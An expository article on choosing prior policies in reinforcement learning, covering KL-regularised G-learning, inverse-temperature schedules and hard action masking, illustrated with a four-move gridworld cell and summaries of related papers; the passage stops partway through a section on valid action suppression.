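# Choosing a prior policy for reinforcement learning

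## Policies, priors and masks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An untrained agent has no information about its task, so its early trials are close to random. Its designers usually do know something about the task, such as that a piece in a board game cannot leave the board, or that reordering stock for a full warehouse loses money. One way to give the agent this knowledge is a prior policy, also called a default policy or reference policy. This is a probability distribution over actions that the designer fixes before learning starts, and departing from it reduces the agent's reward. An action mask is a blunter tool for the same job, since it sets the probability of chosen actions to zero. The agent can therefore never discover that a masked action was worth taking, as it still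 could if a prior policy had only made the action unlikely.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, advised that a prior policy should contain everything the designer knows and nothing else. We need some definitions to apply or test this advice.

### One cell and four moves

A gridworld, a board of squares that researchers use as a simple test bed, can illustrate policies, priors and masks. In this example, the agent starts in a square with a wall to the north, open floor on the other three sides and a goal two squares to the east. The agent's current square is the *state*, s. The agent has four *actions*, a: north, south, east and west. Every move brings a *reward* of −1, so shorter routes to the goal earn a higher total reward. A move into the wall also brings −1 but leaves the agent in the same square. The episode ends when the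 agent reaches the goal.

A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a total discounted reward of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9.

A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If that policy takes the shortest route to the goal, moving east is worth −1.9. Moving north, into the wall, wastes one step and is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. Moving south or west leaves the agent three steps from the goal, so each is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71), or about −3.44. Moving into the wall is therefore worse than moving east but better than moving south or west, which nobody would think of forbidding.

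The *entropy* of a distribution is the average of log 1/p, and it measures how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. With natural logarithms, four equally likely moves have an entropy of log 4, about 1.386, the maximum for four moves. A policy that always goes east has an entropy of zero.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a policy π departs from a prior policy ρ. It is the average of log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)), with actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when π uses an action outside the *support* of ρ, meaning an action to which ρ gives probability zero. The divergence is called the *information cost* when a learning algorithm subtracts it from reward as a penalty. The agent then maximises reward minus 1/β times the information cost, where the weight β is called the inverse temperature.

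Here are three distributions a designer might choose for the cell. The last two columns give the KL divergence of two policies, one that always goes east and one that always walks into the wall.

| Distribution | North (wall) | South, east, west | Entropy | KL, always east | KL, always north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Soft prior | 0.02 | about 0.327 each | 1.175 | 1.119 | 3.912 |
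| Hard mask | 0 | 1/3 each | 1.099 | 1.099 | infinite |

For an agent that should go east, the soft prior and the mask are almost the same, with penalties that differ by 0.02. The difference matters only if walking into the wall turns out to be right. The soft prior then imposes a penalty of 3.912, which a large enough reward can outweigh, while the mask's penalty is infinite, so no reward can outweigh it.

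Programmers get the bottom row by editing the scores behind the probabilities. A policy network, the neural network that replaces a table of probabilities, gives each action a raw score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four equal logits in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They replace the logit of one forbidden action with −100,000,000, which changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.33. The forbidden action's probability is strictly above zero, but too small to matter.

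### What a designer can know about a move

The designer may know that an action is impossible under the rules. Huang and Ontañón start with this case, because a complicated game needs one long list of actions for all its states, and in any given state most of the list does not apply. The list for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, including purchases that the player often lacks the gold to make. Huang and Ontañón also give the example of walking into a wall.

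An agent can still pick an impossible action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the environment may then ignore the action, penalise it or block it. In the model in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026), an invalid action sends the agent to a "cemetery" state, where it collects no reward for the rest of the episode. The cell above blocks the move and lets time run on, which is why the wall move has a value of −2.71 and not something much worse.

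A designer may also know that an action is possible but never useful. Fox and colleagues use the same wall as an example. They write that moving into it is "never a good action", so a designer can delete the move. This is a claim about values, and it has to hold for the whole task. Deleting the move is safe in their gridworld, where the agent can move in eight directions or stay put, and a blocked move counts as an attempt to stay put. Walking into a wall therefore duplicates staying put, and deleting it loses nothing.

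The four-move cell has no action for staying put, so the agent can wait only by walking into the wall. Suppose a cart sometimes occupies the square to the east for a single step, and running into it adds a penalty of 5. On those steps, moving east is worth −6.9, while moving south or west is still worth about −3.44. Walking into the wall is then the best of the four moves, at −2.71. A designer who has heard about the carts but has not seen their timetable can say only that walking into the wall is usually a waste of time.

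Much practical expertise is knowledge that an action is usually but not always harmful. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) give the example of an inventory rule to produce at most twice what customers demanded in the last period, since much of any extra stock will probably sit unsold. They encode such rules as masks even though the rules have exceptions. One of their masks leaves the agent some room by permitting every action within a set distance of the one the rule suggests. They also warn that an overly restrictive mask can prevent the agent from taking better actions.

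Researchers sometimes combine these kinds of knowledge. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid when its preconditions hold and it is safe, so stepping into lava is invalid even where the game allows it. They add that invalid actions cannot accomplish anything useful. They are right that validity differs from optimality, since south and west are valid but bad moves in the cell. But they also assume that some valid action is always better than every invalid one. If the wall move counts as invalid, even one passing cart can make that assumption false.

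The two kinds of knowledge also rest on different evidence. Reboul and colleagues point out that permissibility is deterministic while reward is noisy. One attempt can settle whether the rules allow an action in a given state, and there is no reason to repeat a known violation. They therefore object to the common practice of teaching the rules through penalties, which mixes a certain signal with an uncertain one. The claim that an action is usually harmful is about frequencies, so supporting it takes many trials or somebody's long experience. But checking the rules can also take a lot of work. In their civil engineering example, an action may be a change to a building's design, and finding out whether it is permissible can require extensive simulation.

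If the designer has judged the actions correctly, a probability of zero suits those that are impossible or useless, and a small positive probability suits those that are usually harmful. But designers are sometimes wrong. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) found that in small gridworlds, hard masks built on incomplete or corrupted knowledge forbade actions the task required.

### All prior knowledge, but nothing more

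Fox and colleagues briefly discuss how to choose a prior policy in their work on G-learning, an algorithm that penalizes the agent for departing from that policy. They write that a prior policy can encode any knowledge the designer has about the domain, which can speed up learning if done correctly but hinder it if the prior policy is incorrect. They therefore advise choosing one that "represents all of our prior knowledge, but nothing more". They identify this with the distribution that has the greatest entropy given that knowledge, and cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who made this choice a general principle for assigning probabilities.

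Suppose the designer knows only that north should have a probability of 0.02 in the cell. Many distributions satisfy that condition, including one that gives east 0.90 and south and west 0.04 each, for an entropy of 0.431. The even split in the table has an entropy of 1.175, the most that the condition allows. The advice rules out the lopsided distribution because the designer had no grounds for favoring east. Favoring east happens to be correct here, so an agent that started from that distribution would do well, but a prior that goes beyond the designer's knowledge could also be wrong.

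The source of the 0.02 is less clear. The words "usually but not always harmful" fit 0.1 or 0.001 just as well. The number is the probability of walking into the wall before anyone takes rewards into account. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, cautions against reading such a prior as the probability that the action is optimal. A designer who is sure that carts make waiting the best move on 2 per cent of steps still has to decide what prior probability to give north.

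Fox and colleagues did not test the advice. Every experiment they report uses a uniform prior, which they describe as representing no prior knowledge. Their results are evidence about whether it helps to penalize an agent for departing from a uniform distribution, but not about the benefit of an informed prior or the harm of an incorrect one.

They also overstate a supporting point when they say that Q-learning, the standard algorithm they set out to improve, cannot use soft knowledge such as "usually harmful". Q-learning starts from an arbitrary table of action values, as they explain, so a designer could enter a low value for north and let experience correct it. However, Q-learning lacks a penalty that stays in force after the first few corrections.

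The larger gap is in the inference marked by "therefore". A wrong prior can slow learning, which is a reason to choose one carefully. It does not follow that an agent learns fastest from the distribution that most faithfully describes its designer's knowledge. The best distribution for fast learning depends on the task, the algorithm and the consequences of mistakes, and the passage gives no argument that it is also the most faithful one.

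### Choosing a prior and rewarding randomness

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which Levine surveys, has a confusingly similar name to Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle but uses entropy differently. The agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its own policy π on every step, on top of the ordinary reward. This bonus keeps it from settling on one action too early. In Jaynes's principle, as Fox and colleagues apply it, the designer maximises the entropy of the prior ρ once, before learning.

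With a uniform prior, the difference is easy to miss because the learning calculations give the same result. Take a policy that moves east with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Its entropy is 0.940 and its KL divergence from the uniform prior is 0.446. These add up to 1.386, or log 4, as they would for any policy over four moves. Penalizing the divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Both *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) and *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) note this correspondence. The latter adds that the case for a uniform prior is less obvious when there are very many actions.

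Under the soft prior, an entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the prior have different effects. Suppose all four moves were equally valuable. An agent with an entropy bonus would drift towards a probability of 0.25 for each, including north, the move into the wall. An agent penalised for departing from the soft prior would drift towards 0.02 for north. The penalty now both rewards entropy and subtracts a fixed amount, log 1/ρ(a|s), from the reward for each action. At β = 1 that amount is 3.912 for north and 1.119 for each of the other moves. Levine uses this split when he assumes a uniform prior throughout, since a designer can always move a non-uniform prior into the reward.

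The effect on exploration can therefore be the opposite of what the name suggests. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), a uniform reference policy encourages the agent to explore, while a non-uniform one discourages exploration wherever the reference policy is confident. In the cell with equal values, the agent with the soft prior settles at an entropy of 1.175, compared with 1.386 for the agent with the plain bonus. The designer chose the soft prior by maximising entropy, but the agent explores less because the prior also reflects what the designer knew.

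## How a prior policy acts on learning

An agent with a prior policy departs from it only where the expected gain in reward exceeds the information penalty. The penalty also lowers the agent's value estimate for any state whose best action is improbable under the prior, and for the states that lead to it. A short derivation gives the exact size of both effects.

### From the penalty to the policy

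Over a whole task, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [ r_t − (1/β) · log( π(a_t|s_t) / ρ(a_t|s_t) ) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, write the objective in this form. Fox and colleagues write it with costs to be minimised, which reverses the signs. Averaged over the agent's actions, the logarithm is the information cost.

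Start with a single state and suppose the agent already knows Q(s,a) for each action. Here Q includes the penalties the agent will pay on later steps, but not the penalty for choosing a itself. (Fox and colleagues call this quantity G, hence "G-learning".) The agent then has to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) · [ Q(s,a) − (1/β) · log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) ].

Let Z(s) = Σ ρ(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)), and define a candidate policy

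π_β(a|s) = ρ(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(s,a) = (1/β)·log(π_β(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) + (1/β)·log Z(s). With this in place of Q, the quantity to maximise becomes

(1/β)·log Z(s) − (1/β)·KL(π, π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β. The agent therefore does best by following π_β, and the most it can obtain is the first term, called the *soft value* of the state:

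V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ ρ(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)).

This extends to many steps when Q(s,a) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same solution for tasks of fixed length, computed backwards from the last step.

As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the prior and the soft value approaches the average of Q under the prior. As β grows, the soft value approaches the largest Q among the actions in the prior's support. Setting an action's prior probability to zero masks the action, because its probability under the policy then stays at zero whatever its value.

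### The wall move under a soft prior

In the cell with the passing cart, walking north into the wall is sometimes the best move. Suppose north has a value of 1 and the other three moves each have a value of 0. The soft prior gives north a probability of 0.02 and the other moves a combined 0.98, so the resulting policy chooses north with probability 0.02·e^β / (0.02·e^β + 0.98). The table compares this with the result under the uniform prior.

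| β | North, soft prior | Soft value, soft prior | North, uniform prior | Soft value, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.61 | above 0.999 | 0.86 |

The policy recovers from the unfavourable prior at a lower β than the soft value does. At β = 10 the agent almost always goes north, as it should, but the state's soft value is 0.61 instead of 1. The difference of 0.39 is the penalty, log(1/0.02)/β = 3.912/10, for choosing an action with a prior probability of 0.02.

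North becomes as likely as south when 0.02·exp(βQ(north)) equals 0.327·exp(βQ(south)). Taking logarithms gives the break-even advantage, the amount by which north must be better:

Q(north) − Q(south) = ln(0.327/0.02)/β, or about 2.79/β.

That is 1.40 at β = 2 and 0.56 at β = 5. With the original rewards, waiting at the wall while a cart passes is 0.73 better than going south, ignoring the information cost of later steps, so the agent waits more often than it goes south only when β exceeds about 3.8.

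If the prior probability were 0.1 or 0.001 instead of 0.02, the break-even advantage would be 1.10/β or 5.81/β, respectively. This hundredfold change in the prior probability changes the break-even advantage by a factor of about five, so a rough guess at the probability may be good enough, provided it is not zero.

The same result follows from the earlier split of the penalty into an entropy bonus and a deduction from the reward. For any β, the split is

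−(1/β)·log(π/ρ) = −(1/β)·log π + (1/β)·log ρ.

*Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (Gupta, Hill and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to apply an informative prior with software written for the plain entropy bonus. The last term of the split, the log-prior reward, is the deduction. At β = 2, it lowers the reward for north by 1.96 and the reward for each other move by 0.56, so the difference is again 1.40.

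This deduction shrinks as β rises, so a designer who implements the prior through the reward has to recompute it whenever β changes. Gupta and colleagues also consider deducting a fixed amount for every action except the preferred one, however much the agent has learned. Another technique, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number to each state and adds the difference between successive states' numbers to the reward. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whereas the log-prior reward can change it at any finite β.

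### Learning the values from samples

So far the agent has known its action values. In practice it has to estimate them from experience. In G-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ updates its estimate as follows:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[ r + (γ/β)·log Σ ρ(a′|s′)·exp(βQ(s′,a′)) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. Q-learning uses the same rule with the largest Q(s′,a′) in place of the soft value.

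Suppose the cell has the values in the table, and the agent steps into it from a neighbouring square with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. Q-learning's target for that step is −0.10. At β = 2, G-learning's target is −0.57 with the uniform prior and −0.95 with the soft prior. A low prior probability for one move in one cell therefore lowers the estimated value of every route through that cell.

The update does not depend on how the agent chose action a, so the data can come from any exploration method, including random actions. A designer can use the prior only in the target, or also use it to choose what the agent tries.

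Fox and colleagues proved that, for a fixed β, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of the equations above. The proof requires suitable learning rates and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Its main step is to show that an exact update shrinks the distance between any two tables of values to at most γ times what it was. Fox and colleagues recommend changing β during learning, which the proof does not cover.

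### Why β should rise

The case for changing β starts from Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Suppose all four moves are truly worth 0 and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four averages about 1.03. Q-learning uses the largest estimate in its targets, so the error spreads to neighbouring states. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value.

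Fox and colleagues argue that the errors harm the learned policy most when the true gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. The learner is unlikely to confuse the actions when the gap is much larger, and it loses little reward by confusing them when the gap is much smaller. They add that errors from neighbouring states can make even a clearly inferior action appear best.

Averaging the estimates under the prior avoids the winner's curse. In the example with four worthless moves, the average under a uniform prior has no bias. But if one move is worth 1 and the others 0, that average is 0.25, which is 0.75 below the best move's value. Averaging is therefore better early in learning, when the estimates are mostly noise, and taking the maximum is better once they are mostly right.

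The soft value rises continuously from the average to the maximum as β increases. If the estimates are unbiased, the target is too low, or at best correct, when β is zero, and too high when β is infinite. Some β in between must therefore give an unbiased target. Fox and colleagues point out that this argument proves such a β exists but doesn't show how to find it.

It also depends on weighting the exponentials by ρ. Because the weights sum to one, the soft value cannot exceed the largest estimate. Many papers leave the weights out, which for a uniform prior adds log(number of actions)/β to every soft value, or 0.69 for four moves at β = 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that the unweighted version overestimates at least as much as the maximum does. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) analyses a related update that averages the action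 values under the softmax policy and leaves out the information cost. When the actions have equal true values, this update never overestimates more than the maximum does, and its overestimation increases with β.

In practice, Fox and colleagues used a linear schedule, β_t = kt, where t counts the updates and k is a constant. They chose k by trying different values in short runs and keeping the one that performed best. They also tried making β inversely proportional to a running average of the errors in the updates, with similar results.

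The linear schedule was a heuristic, but later work gave reasons for it. In *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, Fox wrote that existing soft updates lacked a principled schedule, and proposed a formula for choices between two actions. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Abbeel and Fox, 2021) gives this formula as β = 2μ/σ², where μ is the estimated gap between the two action values and σ² is the variance of that estimate. A gap of 1 with a variance of 1 gives β = 2. Four times as much data cuts the variance to a quarter and raises β to 8. β should therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data, as it does in the linear schedule.

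*Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) arrives at the same schedule without noise, in a continuous-time control problem where the algorithm has exact gradients. A strong penalty speeds up convergence but towards the wrong policy, while a weak penalty reduces that error but slows convergence. With a finite set of actions, letting β grow linearly balances the two errors, and the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the running time. With continuous actions, the paper proves a slower rate for a β that grows as the square root of S.

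Neither argument establishes how β should depend on an informative prior, and using a single β for all states causes a problem when the prior is informative. Suppose k is 0.0001 and the agent first reaches the cell with the wall after 100,000 updates. By then β is 10, so an apparent advantage of 0.28 for north would cancel the prior, and one noisy reward can easily produce an advantage that large. The prior has therefore lost most of its influence in a state where the agent has no other information.

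Hu and colleagues avoid this by giving each state its own β, proportional to the number of updates made there. They tested the idea only with a uniform prior, so its value for informative priors is still a conjecture. Their first test used a chain of five states with two actions each and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the count-based schedule learned faster within 300 episodes than Q-learning or soft updates with β fixed at 10, 100 or 1,000. It also had the highest average score in four of six Atari video games, but this result is less convincing because each game had only three runs and scores varied widely. In Q*bert, for example, it averaged 875 with a standard deviation of 1,255, against 828 for the best fixed β.

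### How much return a fixed β can cost

If β stops rising, the agent ends up with a policy that is optimal for the penalised objective but may earn less reward than the best policy available. A bound on the loss takes only a few lines. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy and I(π) its expected discounted information cost. Let π_β be the policy that maximises J − I/β, and let π* be a policy that maximises J alone by taking the optimal action a* in each state. Then

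J(π_β) ≥ J(π_β) − I(π_β)/β ≥ J(π*) − I(π*)/β.

The first inequality holds because the information cost is never negative, and the second because π_β is the best policy for the penalised objective. The lost return, J(π*) − J(π_β), is therefore at most I(π*)/β. In each state, π* pays an information cost of log(1/ρ(a*|s)). The discounted sum of these costs cannot exceed the largest of them divided by 1 − γ, so

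lost return ≤ max over s of log(1/ρ(a*|s)) / (β(1−γ)).

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives this argument for any reference policy, with returns scaled by 1 − γ. For β = 5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.77 for a uniform prior over four actions. It rises to 7.82 if the optimal action has a prior probability of 0.02 in even one state.

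These are worst cases. The calculation assumes the agent must make its least expected move at every step forever, but carts pass only occasionally. It also doesn't account for how quickly the policy improves as β rises. In the single choice where north has a value of 1, the agent loses 1 minus the probability of north: 0.87 at β = 2, 0.25 at β = 5 and 0.002 at β = 10. The one-step bound for this choice, 3.912/β, gives 1.96, 0.78 and 0.39.

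Müller and Cayci proved that this holds in finite problems where the prior gives every action a nonzero probability and every state is visited. Apart from a slower-growing factor, the loss falls exponentially in β, at a rate set by the smallest gap between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. In the wall example, the loss at large β is about 49·e^(−β). The prior determines only the coefficient 49, which is the ratio 0.98/0.02. When the gap is small, β must be much larger before the loss becomes negligible relative to the gap.

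The prior can still affect the final policy as β goes to infinity. Müller and Cayci show that if several policies are optimal, the agent converges to the one closest to the prior in information cost. Suppose north and east turn out to be equally good in the cell and better than the other two moves. The ratio of their probabilities stays at 0.02 to 0.327 for every β, so the agent ends up going north about 6 per cent of the time, without losing any reward. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cautions that the behaviour of these policies as β changes is not well understood in problems too large for a table.

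### The 2015 experiments

Fox and colleagues tested G-learning in gridworlds of 8×8 squares with some interior walls. After each move, the agent could slide into a neighbouring square, with probability 0.15 for each free square beside it and 0.05 for each free diagonal one. They ran three versions with different rewards. In the first, every step brought a reward of −1. In the second, the reward was random, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. In the third, each run drew a new mean between −3 and −1 for every state and action, and the rewards varied around that mean with a standard deviation of 4.

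The experiments compared G-learning with Q-learning and several of its variants, including Double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates to reduce the winner's curse. They also tested G-learning with β held at zero, which always averages over the prior. Each algorithm made 250,000 updates in each of 100 runs, with γ = 0.95. At every step the program drew a state and an action at random, so all the algorithms learned from the same kind of data.

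In both versions with noisy rewards, G-learning did better than every competitor on bias, average state-value error and the quality of the learned policy. Fox and colleagues call the differences statistically significant, though they do not plot confidence intervals. The algorithm that averages over the prior always beat Q-learning at first and then fell behind. This pattern motivated a rising β and is good evidence for both the explanation and the algorithm.

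The comparison slightly favours G-learning, because Fox and colleagues tuned k separately for each version using five preliminary runs. They chose 0.001 for fixed rewards, 0.0001 for noisy rewards and 0.00005 for the version with random means. By the last update, β had reached 250, 25 and 12.5. The best schedule was slower where the noise was greater, as the formula β = 2μ/σ² would predict.

Another experiment used cliff walking, a standard test in which the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, and falling gave −5 and returned the agent to the start. The agent took the action it estimated to be best 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. Q-learning found the short route along the edge but kept falling because of its random moves. G-learning took a safer route and earned more reward while learning. It avoided the cliff even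 better than Expected SARSA, an algorithm that accounts for the agent's random moves when it estimates values.

The reason is the information cost. Next to the edge, the agent has to avoid one of four moves. With a uniform prior, ruling that move out completely incurs a penalty of log(4/3)/β, or about 0.29/β. In this experiment k was 0.000001, so β was 0.1 after 100,000 updates and the penalty was 2.9 per step, almost as much as for three ordinary steps. Further from the edge, a random move does little harm, so the agent can stay close to the prior and incur almost no penalty.

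This benefit probably depends on the prior being uniform. A designer who knew about the cliff might give the step over the edge a very low prior probability. Avoiding that step would then incur almost no penalty, so the penalty would no longer steer G-learning away from the edge. If the agent still explored by choosing uniformly among the four moves, it would sometimes fall, so the designer would need to use the informed prior for exploration too.

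The prior was uniform in all these experiments, so the break-even advantage was always zero. Gupta and colleagues tested an informative prior, but their agent planned with an estimated model of its environment instead of learning by trial and error. One simulated problem had ten states and two actions, and the first action was always better. The agent's model was estimated from only 100 samples per state, so the best policy for the model sometimes chose the wrong action. Lowering the prior probability of the second action increased the resulting policy's reward in the true environment. Gupta and colleagues also report gains over unpenalised policies on search logs from an online shop. The simulation shows that a correct prior can compensate for noisy data, but the experimenters could be sure their prior was correct because they had built the problem.

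### Where the method came from

The penalty is older than G-learning. In control theory, Emanuel Todorov's work on linearly solvable decision problems (2006) used the KL divergence to penalize a controller for changing how a system would behave if left alone. Hilbert Kappen developed a related method, path-integral control. In 2012, Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby studied the trade-off between reward and the information a policy requires, in problems whose rewards and transitions are known. Fox and colleagues, including Tishby, turned the objective from that work into a rule for learning from samples.

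They also distinguished G-learning from methods that penalise departures from the agent's most recent policy. Such a method builds up its preferences through small changes, so an early mistake stays in the policy until later updates cancel it. Hu and colleagues show that the two approaches would give much the same policy if action values never changed. But action values do change during learning, and G-learning applies β to its latest estimates while still measuring the penalty from the original prior. Hong and colleagues note that penalties relative to a reference policy are now common in fine-tuning language models.

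Another line of work, control as inference, explains why the word "prior" seemed natural. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this work to Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and Levine. Control as inference adds to each step an imaginary observation that the step was "optimal", with probability exp(r). Finding a good policy then means working out which actions are probable given that every step was optimal. The answer has the form of Bayes' rule, with ρ(a|s) as the prior probability and exp(Q(s,a)) as the likelihood.

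The match with Bayes' rule is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth −2. G-learning uses the average, 0. Exact inference gives log((e² + e^(−2))/2), or about 1.33, because observing that everything went well is evidence that the agent was lucky. Levine points out that an agent using such values would take extreme risks, and prevents this by keeping the probabilities of outcomes fixed during inference. The corrected method averages over next states as G-learning does, but it only approximates Bayesian inference. A justification for choosing priors in Bayesian statistics therefore does not automatically apply to prior policies.

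## How hard action masking acts on learning

A hard mask prevents the agent from choosing an action and also removes that action from the calculation that updates the policy. The agent therefore learns nothing about the action while it is masked.

### What happens to the gradient

Programmers mostly use masks with policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then receives a return G. The algorithm moves each logit by G times the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to that logit. The derivative is 1 − π(a|s) for the logit of a and −π(b|s) for the logit of any other action b.

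Huang and Ontañón work out how hard action masking affects learning in an example with four equal logits and a return of 1, where the agent takes the first action and the third is invalid.

| | Taken | Second | Third (invalid) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the network's score for the third action with −100,000,000 before the softmax. Changing that score has no effect on the probabilities, so their derivative with respect to it is zero.

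Huang and Ontañón show that an algorithm can mask its own policy and still climb towards higher reward. The policy gradient theorem, which guarantees the direction of the update, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the network's parameters. Masking keeps them differentiable because it leaves each valid logit unchanged and replaces each invalid one with a constant. The update is therefore the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The guarantee doesn't extend to the network's behaviour without the mask.

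*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, a 2026 paper on factory scheduling, points out that training lowers the logit of a valid action that turns out badly but leaves a masked action's logit unchanged. Suppose the logits in the four-move cell start at 0, and training with north masked takes east to 3 and south and west to −1.5 each. With the mask on, the agent goes east 98 per cent of the time. If the designer then lifts the mask, the agent goes north into the wall with probability 0.046 and south with probability 0.010, because it has learned to avoid south and west but not the wall.

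A common programming mistake, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, is to sample actions from the masked distribution but compute the update from the unmasked one. In their example, if all three valid actions return 1, they are equally good and the correct updates average to zero. The naive updates instead raise each valid logit by 0.083 on average and lower the invalid one by 0.25. In the strategy game described below, naive masking matched or beat correct masking on the three smaller maps. But the policy changed far more between updates with naive masking, and on the largest map the agent needed 49 per cent of its training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking.

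### A mask as the limit of a prior

The policy that best trades off reward against KL divergence from the prior ρ has logits log ρ(a|s) + βQ(s,a). *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) masks actions in the same way, by adding log m to each logit, where m is 1 for an available action and approaches zero for an eliminated one. A hard mask is therefore the limit of a prior as its probability for some action goes to zero with β fixed.

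The break-even advantage grows slowly as the prior probability approaches zero. In the wall cell at β = 5, the break-even advantage for north was 0.56 with a prior probability of 0.02. It is 1.62 with a probability of 0.0001, and only 3.46 with one in a hundred million. A moderate reward can therefore outweigh a prior probability that looks negligible. Adding −100,000,000 to the logit would raise the break-even advantage to 20 million, and a computer rounds the resulting probability to zero.

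If the prior gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no value of β can make the trained policy choose it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out the extreme case for language models trained on right and wrong answers. If the reference policy gives no probability to any right answer, neither does any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. All these policies earn zero reward, so the best one is the reference policy itself. A mask that covers every rewarded action would stop learning in the same way.

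### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

In 2020, the usual alternative to masking was to penalize each invalid action. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had at most 200 steps per game to harvest resources and carry them back to its base. It earned a reward of 1 for each harvest and 1 for each delivery, up to a total of 40.

To give an order, the agent first has to pick a square that holds one of its units, and usually only two squares do. A random pick succeeds one time in eight on a 4×4 map but only about one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The mask covered this choice and the choice of attack target, but the agent could still give a valid unit an impossible order.

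The table gives the average return over four training runs of 500,000 steps each. The penalised column shows the best result among penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

| Map | Masked | Best penalised | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties were also hard to tune. On the 4×4 map, a penalty of 0.01 led to the full return, but a penalty of 1 led to zero return. Agents with the larger penalty stopped choosing invalid units, but they also stopped exploring. On the largest map, agents with no penalty picked an invalid unit about 198 times per game.

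When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training on the 24×24 map, the agent made about 150 invalid picks per game. This is expected with a zero gradient, since nothing in training had taught the network to avoid those squares. These agents still did much better than the penalised ones, as Huang and Ontañón stress, but the penalised agents had learned almost nothing on the larger maps.

### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

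Wasted trials are one reason agents do badly without masks. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues identified another, which they call valid action suppression. In the survival game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a ladder leading down. Everywhere else it wastes a step, so each update lowers its logit. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so the logit for "descend" also falls at the ladder, even before the agent has reached it.

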